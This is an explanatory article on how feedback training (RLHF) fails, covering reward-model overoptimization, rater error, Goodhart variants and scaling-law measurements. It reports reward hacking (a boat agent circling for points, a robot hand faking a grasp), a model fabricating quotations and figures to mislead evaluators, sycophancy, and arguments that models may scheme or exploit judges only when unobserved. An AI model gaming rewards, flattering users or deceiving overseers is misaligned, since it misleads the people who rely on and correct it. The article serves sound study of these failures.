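# Reward-Model Overoptimization, Sycophancy and Misled Evaluators: Did Theory Predict the Failures of Feedback Training?

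## How feedback training works and where it can go wrong

Feedback training, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a language model so that people rate its answers more highly. After its first training, a language model only continues text, because it has learned only which words tend to follow which. To make it useful, developers collect human judgments of sample answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second.

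The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI researchers then applied it to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). It became standard after *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained using the judgments of 40 contractors. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Developers now add further stages, such as reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Nathan Lambert's online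 textbook, the *RLHF Book*, describes feedback training as the stage that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

The method also fails in recognisable ways. Models have produced text that scores highly but reads badly (overoptimization) and have agreed with users who were wrong (sycophancy). Some evidence suggests they have also argued for wrong answers well enough that paid evaluators accepted them. Following a single prompt through the process shows where each failure arises.

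### One prompt from start to finish

The prompt is a Reddit post that Stiennon and colleagues reprint. In it, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he has his first ever date the next day, at the beach. The task is to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

Training begins with a model called the starting policy. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, so two draws usually give two different summaries. One summary in the paper mentions the beach and the girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring. Suppose a second draw leaves out the beach. A rater reads the post and both summaries and picks the better one. That choice is the only human input collected for this pair. Ziegler and colleagues asked for choices because people were inconsistent when giving fine-grained marks, and comparisons carried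 almost as much information. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of nearly 65,000 comparisons.

Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it to the comparisons with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

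If the summary with the beach scores 2 and the one without it scores 1, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, so the rater should choose the beach about 73% of the time. A 3-point lead raises this to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates who will win. Fitting means adjusting the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the difference in scores.

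Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. More importantly, the network gives a score to any text, including text unlike anything the raters saw.

The last step is to optimise the policy against the score. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually PPO, proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million such rounds with a reward model that, for summaries, was fitted to 60,000 human labels, so the reward model does nearly all the grading in feedback training.

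Best-of-n is a simpler way to use the same score. It draws $n$ answers from the policy, without changing it, and keeps the one with the highest score. A simple calculation shows why optimisation makes the reward model's errors more likely to affect the result. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is bad but gets the top score because of an error in the reward model. The chance of choosing such an answer is about 4% with $n=4$ and 63% with $n=100$, although the policy and the reward model are the same in both cases.

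The method can still do its job. For the beach post, the larger of the two policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained wrote a summary that was fuller than the starting policy's and mentioned the bicycle ride and the nervousness. After a correction for length, raters preferred that policy's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time.

### The penalty for drifting

If training raised the score and did nothing else, the policy would move towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and maximise

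$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of this training, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which the developers choose. KL divergence measures that drift. To estimate it, we draw many answers from $\pi$, divide each answer's probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result, measured in nats, is zero if the two policies are identical. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes 2.3 nats.

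The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, but they write $\beta$ for the reciprocal, so a larger $\beta$ in their paper means stronger optimisation. Suppose the two beach summaries, with scores of 2 and 1, are the only possible answers and start out equally likely. The better-scoring one ends up with 73% of the probability when $\beta=1$, 88% when $\beta=0.5$, and practically all of it when $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.5$, the new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.33 nats, but swapping the two policies gives 0.43. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners call it one.

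The formula also shows that the penalty discourages rare answers without ruling them out. At $\beta=0.5$, an answer that starts out a million times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its score is about 7 points higher. If the reward model scores some strange string of words that much higher than ordinary answers, the penalty will not stop the policy from finding it.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and within the range where the reward model is still valid. In their style tasks, they also used it to keep the text coherent, since the raters judged only style. Most implementations still use a penalty of this kind as of 2026, according to the RLHF Book.

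### Three rewards and the two gaps between them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that "better" has meant so far. The intended reward is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. The rater's reward is what a human judge approves, typically under a time limit that can lead even skilled judges to take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. The third, the reward model's score, is the only one that training raises directly.

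This process can go wrong in two ways. Raters may approve what the developers would not want (rater error), or the reward model may incorrectly predict what raters would approve (reward-model error).

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately optimised a policy much too hard against an early reward model. The policy ended up about 250 nats from its start, which makes its typical summary more than $10^{100}$ times likelier than it had been. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in swearing and a "pls". The same misspelt phrases appear in its summaries of quite different posts. The summaries still roughly convey the gist of each post, but they are badly written. As optimisation went on, raters increasingly preferred human-written summaries to samples from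 such policies, so the reward model's score no longer tracked the human approval it was built to predict.

Wen and colleagues give an example of rater error. They trained a model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers, and gave human evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. One question was about shifting funds to open-access journals. The model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds. Before feedback training, its argument for that answer was vague. Afterwards it supplied quotations, named researchers and figures in billions of dollars, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated evidence. The evaluator agreed with the model, explaining that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." A reward model that predicted this evaluator's judgments perfectly would also have approved the answer. This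 single example doesn't show how often training leads to such answers.

In practice, researchers can tell the two errors apart by showing the high-scoring answer to raters. If the raters reject it, the reward model was wrong. If they accept it but careful judges with no time limit reject it, the raters were wrong. But a reward model also learns the mistakes of the raters it is trained on, so both errors can contribute to a single bad answer.

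More data and larger networks reduce reward-model error, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8%. Some of the remaining error was systematic, because the reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. When a small edit improved a summary and also made it shorter, human judges chose the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

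Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct rater error, because the new comparisons repeat the same mistake. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this early. Their summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and raters liked the results more than the researchers did, perhaps because some raters used copying as a quick check for accuracy. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an even earlier case, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. The developers fixed this without changing the reward model, by adding thick lines to the image so that people could judge depth.

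The intended reward depends on whose intentions it represents. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and they did not claim to have aligned it with human values in general. This matters a good deal for advice or politics, though little for tasks with a right answer.

### Goodhart's law and agent theory

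Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and later writers divided the law into four variants according to how the measure fails. The law can apply at two points in feedback training, because the score stands in for the rater's approval and the approval stands in for what the developers want. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of the goal.

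The law is too vague to predict much, though. It doesn't specify how far a measure can be optimised before it fails, or whether the raters or the reward model will fail first. Whether theory predicted the failures depends on which theory is meant and whether it made more specific predictions than this.

Agent theory, also called agent foundations, is the mathematical study of idealised agents, which have beliefs and a goal and choose whichever action serves the goal best. The field is most closely associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Typical problems are how an agent should decide when others can predict its decision, how it can reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and whether a system that pursues a goal could have any reason to let its operators correct it.

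Much reasoning about feedback training doesn't depend on any of this. Some of it is informal, such as the good argument that a contractor paid for work that looks clean will deliver work that looks clean. Statistics can be more exact. For example, the top scorer out of a hundred on a noisy test is probably less able than the score suggests. The same effect occurs when picking the heaviest of a hundred potatoes on an imprecise scale, so it doesn't depend on anyone having goals. Machine-learning theory studies models fitted to data, including how a reward model's errors shrink with more comparisons and which policy maximises the penalised objective above.

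A result therefore belongs to agent theory only if its conclusion depends on assuming an idealised agent with beliefs and goals. The border is not sharp, since reinforcement learning has its own mathematics of rewards and optimal choices. The classification depends on an argument's content rather than who made it, so a warning in plain prose from a MIRI researcher is still an informal argument, and a theorem about noisy selection is still statistics.

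Did anyone predict these failures in enough detail to distinguish rater error from reward-model error and say how harder optimisation would affect each? And did anyone need agent theory to find, explain or treat the failures, or would more ordinary tools have been enough?

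## What was warned of before the failures were measured

The earliest warnings were about people gaming measures. Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, held that the more officials rely on a number, the more pressure people face to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. Writers usually cite a 1979 paper for this claim, though some date his first version to 1969. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell, and then Goodhart, with noticing the problem independently.

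Campbell's claim implies that people will game a number more when more depends on it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) retells a case from England's health service in the 2000s. After the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances or cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been.

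In the early 1970s, several central banks targeted quantities that had moved steadily with inflation, and in most cases the relationship broke down. Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, in terms of measures and targets, is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

Both men generalised from failures that had already happened, and both held that a measure fails because people react to it. A language model in training needn't have any stake in its score, so the two laws apply to feedback training only by analogy, unless a measure can also fail when nobody reacts to it.

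The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in 2006 that even when estimates are right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best tends to be too high. They called this the optimizer's curse, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make the same point in *Embedded Agency*. Suppose ten projects are worth exactly the same, and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of £1 million. On average, the project with the highest estimate will look about £1.5 million better than it is. With a hundred projects, the gap grows to about £2.5 million, even though nobody has manipulated the estimates. This result predicts that scores will increasingly overstate quality as the search widens, but not that a wider search will find worse options.

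### Warnings and sightings in 2016 and 2017

In June 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One co-author, Olah (2016), criticized most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and wanted to tie the discussion to working machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

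"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates Goodhart's law with a cleaning robot. A designer notices that the robot uses more bleach when it cleans an office more successfully, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. Another robot, rewarded for seeing no mess, closes its eyes. The paper also warns that when a human gives the reward, a capable enough system would have a reason to coerce that person.

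*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* comes closest to feedback training in its passage on rewards that a neural network has learned. Researchers already knew that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. The paper reasoned that a learned reward function could be hacked in a similar way if it had "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". Some outputs would then look absurd to people but score extremely well. Four years later, Stiennon and colleagues optimised too hard against a reward model and got misspelt summaries that fit this description fairly well.

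The argument was informal and came from people who built such systems, a year before Christiano and colleagues trained deep networks on human comparisons. The warning about learned rewards therefore came before anyone had seen that failure in feedback training, though reward hacking in general was already familiar. The paper cites an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a timekeeping circuit but produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. It also notes that reinforcement learning agents already exploited glitches to win video games.

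The best-known example came later in 2016, when Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. The developers had specified the wrong reward, so neither a rater nor a reward model was at fault.

A language example came in 2017, when Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher trained a summariser by reinforcement learning on ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* reported that training on ROUGE alone raised the score but made the summaries less readable to human judges. Adding ordinary training on human-written text restored readability. ROUGE stood in for human approval, much as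 a reward model does now. In the same year, raters approved of OpenAI's robot hand when it only appeared to grasp an object, so rater error was present in the first months of feedback training with deep networks.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave such cases a common mathematical form. They came after the boat race, which is their first example. In their model every situation $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes only

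$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big),$$

where $C_s$ is a corruption function that may differ from one situation to the next. A bug, a broken sensor and a deceived supervisor all count as corruption.

They first prove that if every kind of corruption is possible, no policy does well in the worst case. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, where the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption is changed so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. An agent that averages 0.9 in one world must average 0.1 in the other, and it can't tell from its observations which world it is in. For a chatbot, the mirror worlds would be one where raters approve of right answers and one where they approve of wrong answers, with identical ratings in both.

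Everitt and colleagues concede that this is unsurprising, since they allow the observed reward to have no connection with the true one. The theorem doesn't predict any particular failure, but it explains why more feedback of the same kind can't reveal that the feedback is wrong. Developers need some other information, such as a set of situations where they know the reward is sound. The theorem also holds for every policy, whether or not it has goals, so it isn't strictly agent theory. Their second negative result is, because it concerns idealised agents that hold beliefs about which world they are in and try to allow for corruption. Such agents can still do almost as badly as possible, even when only a limited number of situations are corrupt, good ones are plentiful and the agent can move about freely.

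### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in a blog post. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then defined them more carefully, using $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the measure optimised in its place. Answer length can illustrate all four mechanisms. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length is a rough sign of quality that a reward model can easily learn to rely on.

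**Regressional Goodhart** is another name for the optimizer's curse. Selecting for a measure also selects for whatever separates it from the goal. The simplest model is $M = G + \text{noise}$, where in this example $M$ is an answer's length, $G$ is its quality and the noise is rambling. If quality and rambling vary independently and by the same amount, only half of an answer's extra length reflects extra quality. The longest of a hundred answers will be about 3.5 units longer than average but only about 1.8 units better, measuring both in standard deviations of quality. Picking the longest of ten thousand raises the gain in quality to about 2.7. With noise like this, the measure overstates the gain, but harder selection still helps.

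Correcting scores for error can sometimes improve the choice of answer as well as the estimate of its quality. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a measure that is always wrong by 10 points, equally likely to be too high or too low, while true quality is rarely more than a point or two from zero. A score of 10.5 then almost certainly means a quality of 0.5, and a score of −9 means a quality of 1. Anyone who knows this error pattern can pick the second answer, which is better despite its lower score.

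**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Let $\ell$ be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and suppose its quality is $\ell - \ell^2/8$. Below a hundred words, quality rises almost in a straight line, so a reward model fitted to short answers would learn that each extra hundred words adds nearly a point. But quality peaks at 400 words and falls back to zero at 800, where the reward model would predict a score of more than 7. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change in regime, in which the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as it would if the screen cut off every answer at 1,000 words. In both cases, the early data can show no sign of the problem.

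**Causal Goodhart** is the mistake of treating correlation as causation. Answer length and quality are correlated because informativeness increases both, but a writer told to produce longer answers can pad them without adding information. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which later measured overoptimization experimentally, uses answer length as its example and predicts that the result will look much like the regressional case.

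The two accounts differ slightly. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal variant for cases where someone intervenes. Picking the longest of a hundred existing answers is selection. By their definitions, a mistaken idea of why long answers are good can make regressional or extremal errors worse in that case, but it cannot produce a causal error. The causal label fits reinforcement learning better than best-of-n, which only selects, because reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes and can teach it to pad its answers.

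**Adversarial Goodhart** needs a second party with a different goal. Suppose an advertiser can insert text into answers and knows that the longest answer wins. If it puts its slogan only into the most padded answers, few answers contain the slogan but most of the winners do. A related case is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. Paying writers by the word would work the same way. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautioned that its measured curves might not hold for models that could.

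The variants predict different results as optimisation increases. Quality should rise more slowly than the score in the regressional case, peak and then fall in the extremal case, and stay flat under pure padding. In the adversarial case, quality depends on the adversary's goal. A developer can't tell from the taxonomy which of these results a given reward model will produce.

The Goodhart taxonomy also doesn't sort real cases cleanly. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* counts the boat race as extremal and tampering with human feedback data as causal. But it leaves unclear where the regressional category ends and the extremal one begins, and it notes that an adversary can exploit any gap between measure and goal. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be much use, and that the regressional one doesn't feel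 like what the original law was about. The second objection seems right about Goodhart's own case, in which the relationship between measure and goal itself broke down. But the regressional category, in which selection favors noise in the measure, is still the obvious place to start with best-of-n.

MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced the taxonomy of Goodhart's law as part of the institute's own work, but the taxonomy is mostly statistics and causal reasoning, and Manheim and Garrabrant call their subject "simple statistical misalignments". Only the adversarial variant assumes an agent with goals. The taxonomy also came after the failures with the boat, the ROUGE summaries and the robot hand, so it did more to organise known failures than to predict new ones.

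### From measures to judges

*Embedded Agency* went further by predicting the order in which the variants would appear. The paper surveys what is missing from a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, and it discusses Goodhart's law in the case where one agent builds a more capable successor to pursue its goals. Demski and Garrabrant expected the variants to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They found the extremal kind especially worrying because weak optimisation may show no sign of trouble before behaviour changes sharply. Experiments can test this claim, although it includes no numbers. A year later Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a related result about measures that leave out part of the goal.

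Demski and Garrabrant also saw that a perfect reward model would not be enough. If a search optimises proposals hard enough to look good to a particular judge, that judge, human or not, can't be relied on to notice what is wrong with them. The problem would therefore remain "even if a system's judgments about values perfectly reflect a human's". This warning separates rater error from reward-model error more clearly than any other before 2020. The robot hand had already shown one instance of the problem, but Demski and Garrabrant expected it wherever optimisation is strong.

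The point about judges is an informal argument, although it appears in a survey of agent theory. The adversarial argument depends much more on that theory. In that argument, a search through a rich enough space of programs may find some that are themselves optimisers with goals of their own, and these would have a reason to behave well until testing ended. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of taking the best, were discussed as a partial defence.

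Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, published *What failure looks like* in March 2019. In the first part, he predicted that machine learning would increase our ability to "get what we can measure" and so lead to a slow-rolling catastrophe. He argued that machine learning improves whatever has a convenient measure faster than it improves the rest. One of his examples contrasted persuading someone with helping them find out what is true, which is very close to what Wen and colleagues tried to measure in 2024.

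This is an informal argument from someone who built the method. It is also a forecast about whole societies over many years that no laboratory result could settle. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the first part as a story in which machine learning keeps pushing up convenient measures long after they stop tracking what people want. Its author raised three objections to treating the story as likely enough to worry about, but did not claim that any was decisive. A laboratory can at least test whether there is a point where a given reward model's score stops tracking what people want.

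Two years later, the warnings turned to the character of the model that training would produce. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, published on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra (2021) asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it. She sorted the applicants into saints, who want to help; sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions; and schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The child can only judge candidates by tests a child can devise, and all three types can pass them.

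Cotra's sycophant is any model that aims at the judge's approval, including one that covers up a loss because the judge would be upset to hear of it. She predicted that training on approval would favour such models wherever the judge can't check the work, and that their failures would be hard to see from the ratings. Researchers had not yet measured sycophancy in language models when she wrote. Her argument relies on an analogy with hiring, not on theorems about agents, although the models it describes have goals. In a longer 2022 report, she described a model that understands its own training and does whatever earns reward, which she called playing the training game. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that raters' systematic errors would teach a capable model to exploit them.

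Richard Ngo first circulated his version of the argument in 2022, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) revised it as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They thought earlier writing had relied too much on abstract concepts from classical AI, and they tied the argument to feedback training. Human feedback rewards a policy both for looking harmless and for getting useful results, and where the two conflict, the policy can earn more reward by exploiting what its judges miss. They expected this to get worse as models acquired situational awareness, Cotra's term for a model's ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances. A model that could predict what supervisors would notice might behave well nearly all the time and cheat only where they weren't looking.

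Part of that argument reports what others had already found, so it did not count as a prediction by 2024. The published version cites the robot hand, the badly written summaries reported by Stiennon and colleagues, and later experiments in which models trained on feedback matched a supervisor's stated views regardless of the truth. Ngo and colleagues make a further claim that is harder to test, that penalising the misbehaviour supervisors catch also rewards misbehaviour subtle enough to escape them. Cheating should then start out crude and become subtler as training continues. A developer who saw fewer bad answers after a round of training could not tell from the ratings alone whether the model had improved or had learned what the raters overlook.

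## How the true score rises and then falls under optimisation

The early warnings left open how far a developer could optimise a reward model before it failed, and how suddenly it would fail. The first useful measurement came from the experiment that produced the misspelt summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against the same early reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with summaries written by people.

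Under a strong penalty, the policies stayed close to the starting policy and wrote better summaries than it did. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted that raters would like the summaries more and more. The raters' actual approval rose at first, then levelled off and fell, forming an inverted U when plotted against KL divergence. Under the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the raters' judgements, so the summaries it scored higher tended to be worse. The optimizer's curse alone cannot explain the decline in approval.

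A handful of policies and one reward model can't show where the peak will lie next time. Locating it with human raters is expensive. Estimating how often raters prefer one policy's summaries, with a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 judgments, and a curve needs many policies.

### A reward model in place of the raters

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the cost of human raters by using a large reward model in their place. This "gold" model was the reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in a network) OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. They defined its score as the true score.

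Gao and colleagues had a policy write 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, after dropping two smaller models that did little better than chance. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and measured the gold score of its answers. Scores are scaled so that the starting policy's answers average zero and gold scores have a standard deviation of one.

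They optimised by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy follows from $n$ alone. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n returns that answer when the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, which makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. For the answers that best-of-n returns, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

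$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Measured in nats, even a very large search stays fairly close to the starting policy. Picking the best of 10 answers gives a policy 1.4 nats away, picking the best of 1,000 gives one 5.9 nats away, and picking the best of 60,000 gives one 10.0 nats away.

### The two curves

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. The curves have a simple form if we write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence:

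$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how steeply the gold score rises, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty, which is usually written with the same letter. Both constants vary with the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted, so the formulas describe the curves but don't explain them.

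Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, values chosen only for illustration. The gold score is then $d - 0.2d^2$. It peaks where its slope, $1 - 0.4d$, reaches zero, at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2.5$. That is 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 answers. The height of the peak is $\alpha^2/(4\beta) = 1.25$. (One caption in the paper prints $\alpha/2\beta$ as the height, but that is the value of $d$ at which the peak occurs.)

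| Answers drawn ($n$) | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The first ten answers provide most of the available gain. Losses beyond the peak are mild because $n$ has to grow exponentially to increase $d$. Bringing the gold score back to zero would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

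Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, and Stiennon and colleagues' worst policy ended about 250 nats from its start. The gold score falls more gently under the reinforcement-learning formula than under the best-of-n formula, though, because $\log d$ grows more slowly than $d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it peaks at about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148. Whatever the constants, the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement-learning formula. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep climb. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this but kept the formula because the alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

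The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it accurately predicted gold scores beyond the range of the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each curve and checked them against the rest. This was a weaker test because they had already seen data of that kind when they chose the formula. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

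The gold score bent gradually in these curves, whereas Demski and Garrabrant had worried that weak optimisation might give no sign of trouble before behaviour changed sharply. The early part of the curve was enough to forecast the later part, but the forecast requires gold scores. A developer who has only the proxy score sees it keep rising, and has to pay raters to learn whether the true score has started to bend.

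### What moves the peak

Larger reward models tolerate more optimisation. As the proxies grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit proxies of every size. Results from small proxies can therefore help predict how much the true score will rise before it peaks with a larger one. The peak is sensitive to $\beta$. In the best-of-n example above, halving $\beta$ to 0.1 would double the peak's height and move it from 6.25 to 25 nats.

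More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons made almost no difference. On a measure of prediction error where random guessing gives 0.693, proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the error to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues saw no substantial difference in the threshold between smaller and larger proxies, but they warned that this might be an artefact of their set-up, since it contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

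"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one began with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This surprised the researchers, because a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors faster and so peak sooner. Two sizes provide little evidence, however. The comparison is also a poor test of the worry that Ngo and colleagues later developed, in which a policy exploits its judges because it understands its situation, since a GPT-3 model of 6 billion parameters was unlikely to do that.

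Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n only selects among samples, whereas reinforcement learning builds each change on the last, and a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. A safe KL limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

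Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty matters most for practice, since developers rely on the penalty to prevent overoptimisation. Most of the study's reinforcement-learning runs had no penalty. Adding one gave the policy a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but left its gold score at that divergence unchanged. A policy that the penalty held at 20 nats therefore had no higher gold score than an unpenalised policy whose training stopped at 20 nats. In this experiment the penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved, but someone still had to work out where to set the limit. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might depend heavily on the training settings, and they considered repeated rounds of fresh labelling as another way to limit the damage.

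### Where the gold model and people part

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n chose with a small proxy of 12 million parameters. The best of 10 was "A sponge", the usual solution. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado. The proxy scored the tornado at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23. The gold model's scores matched common sense up to this point, at −0.34 for the tornado and 0.48 for the sponge.

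With 30,000 draws, the winning answer described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Most people would prefer the sponge answer, but in this experiment the pothole answer counts as better.

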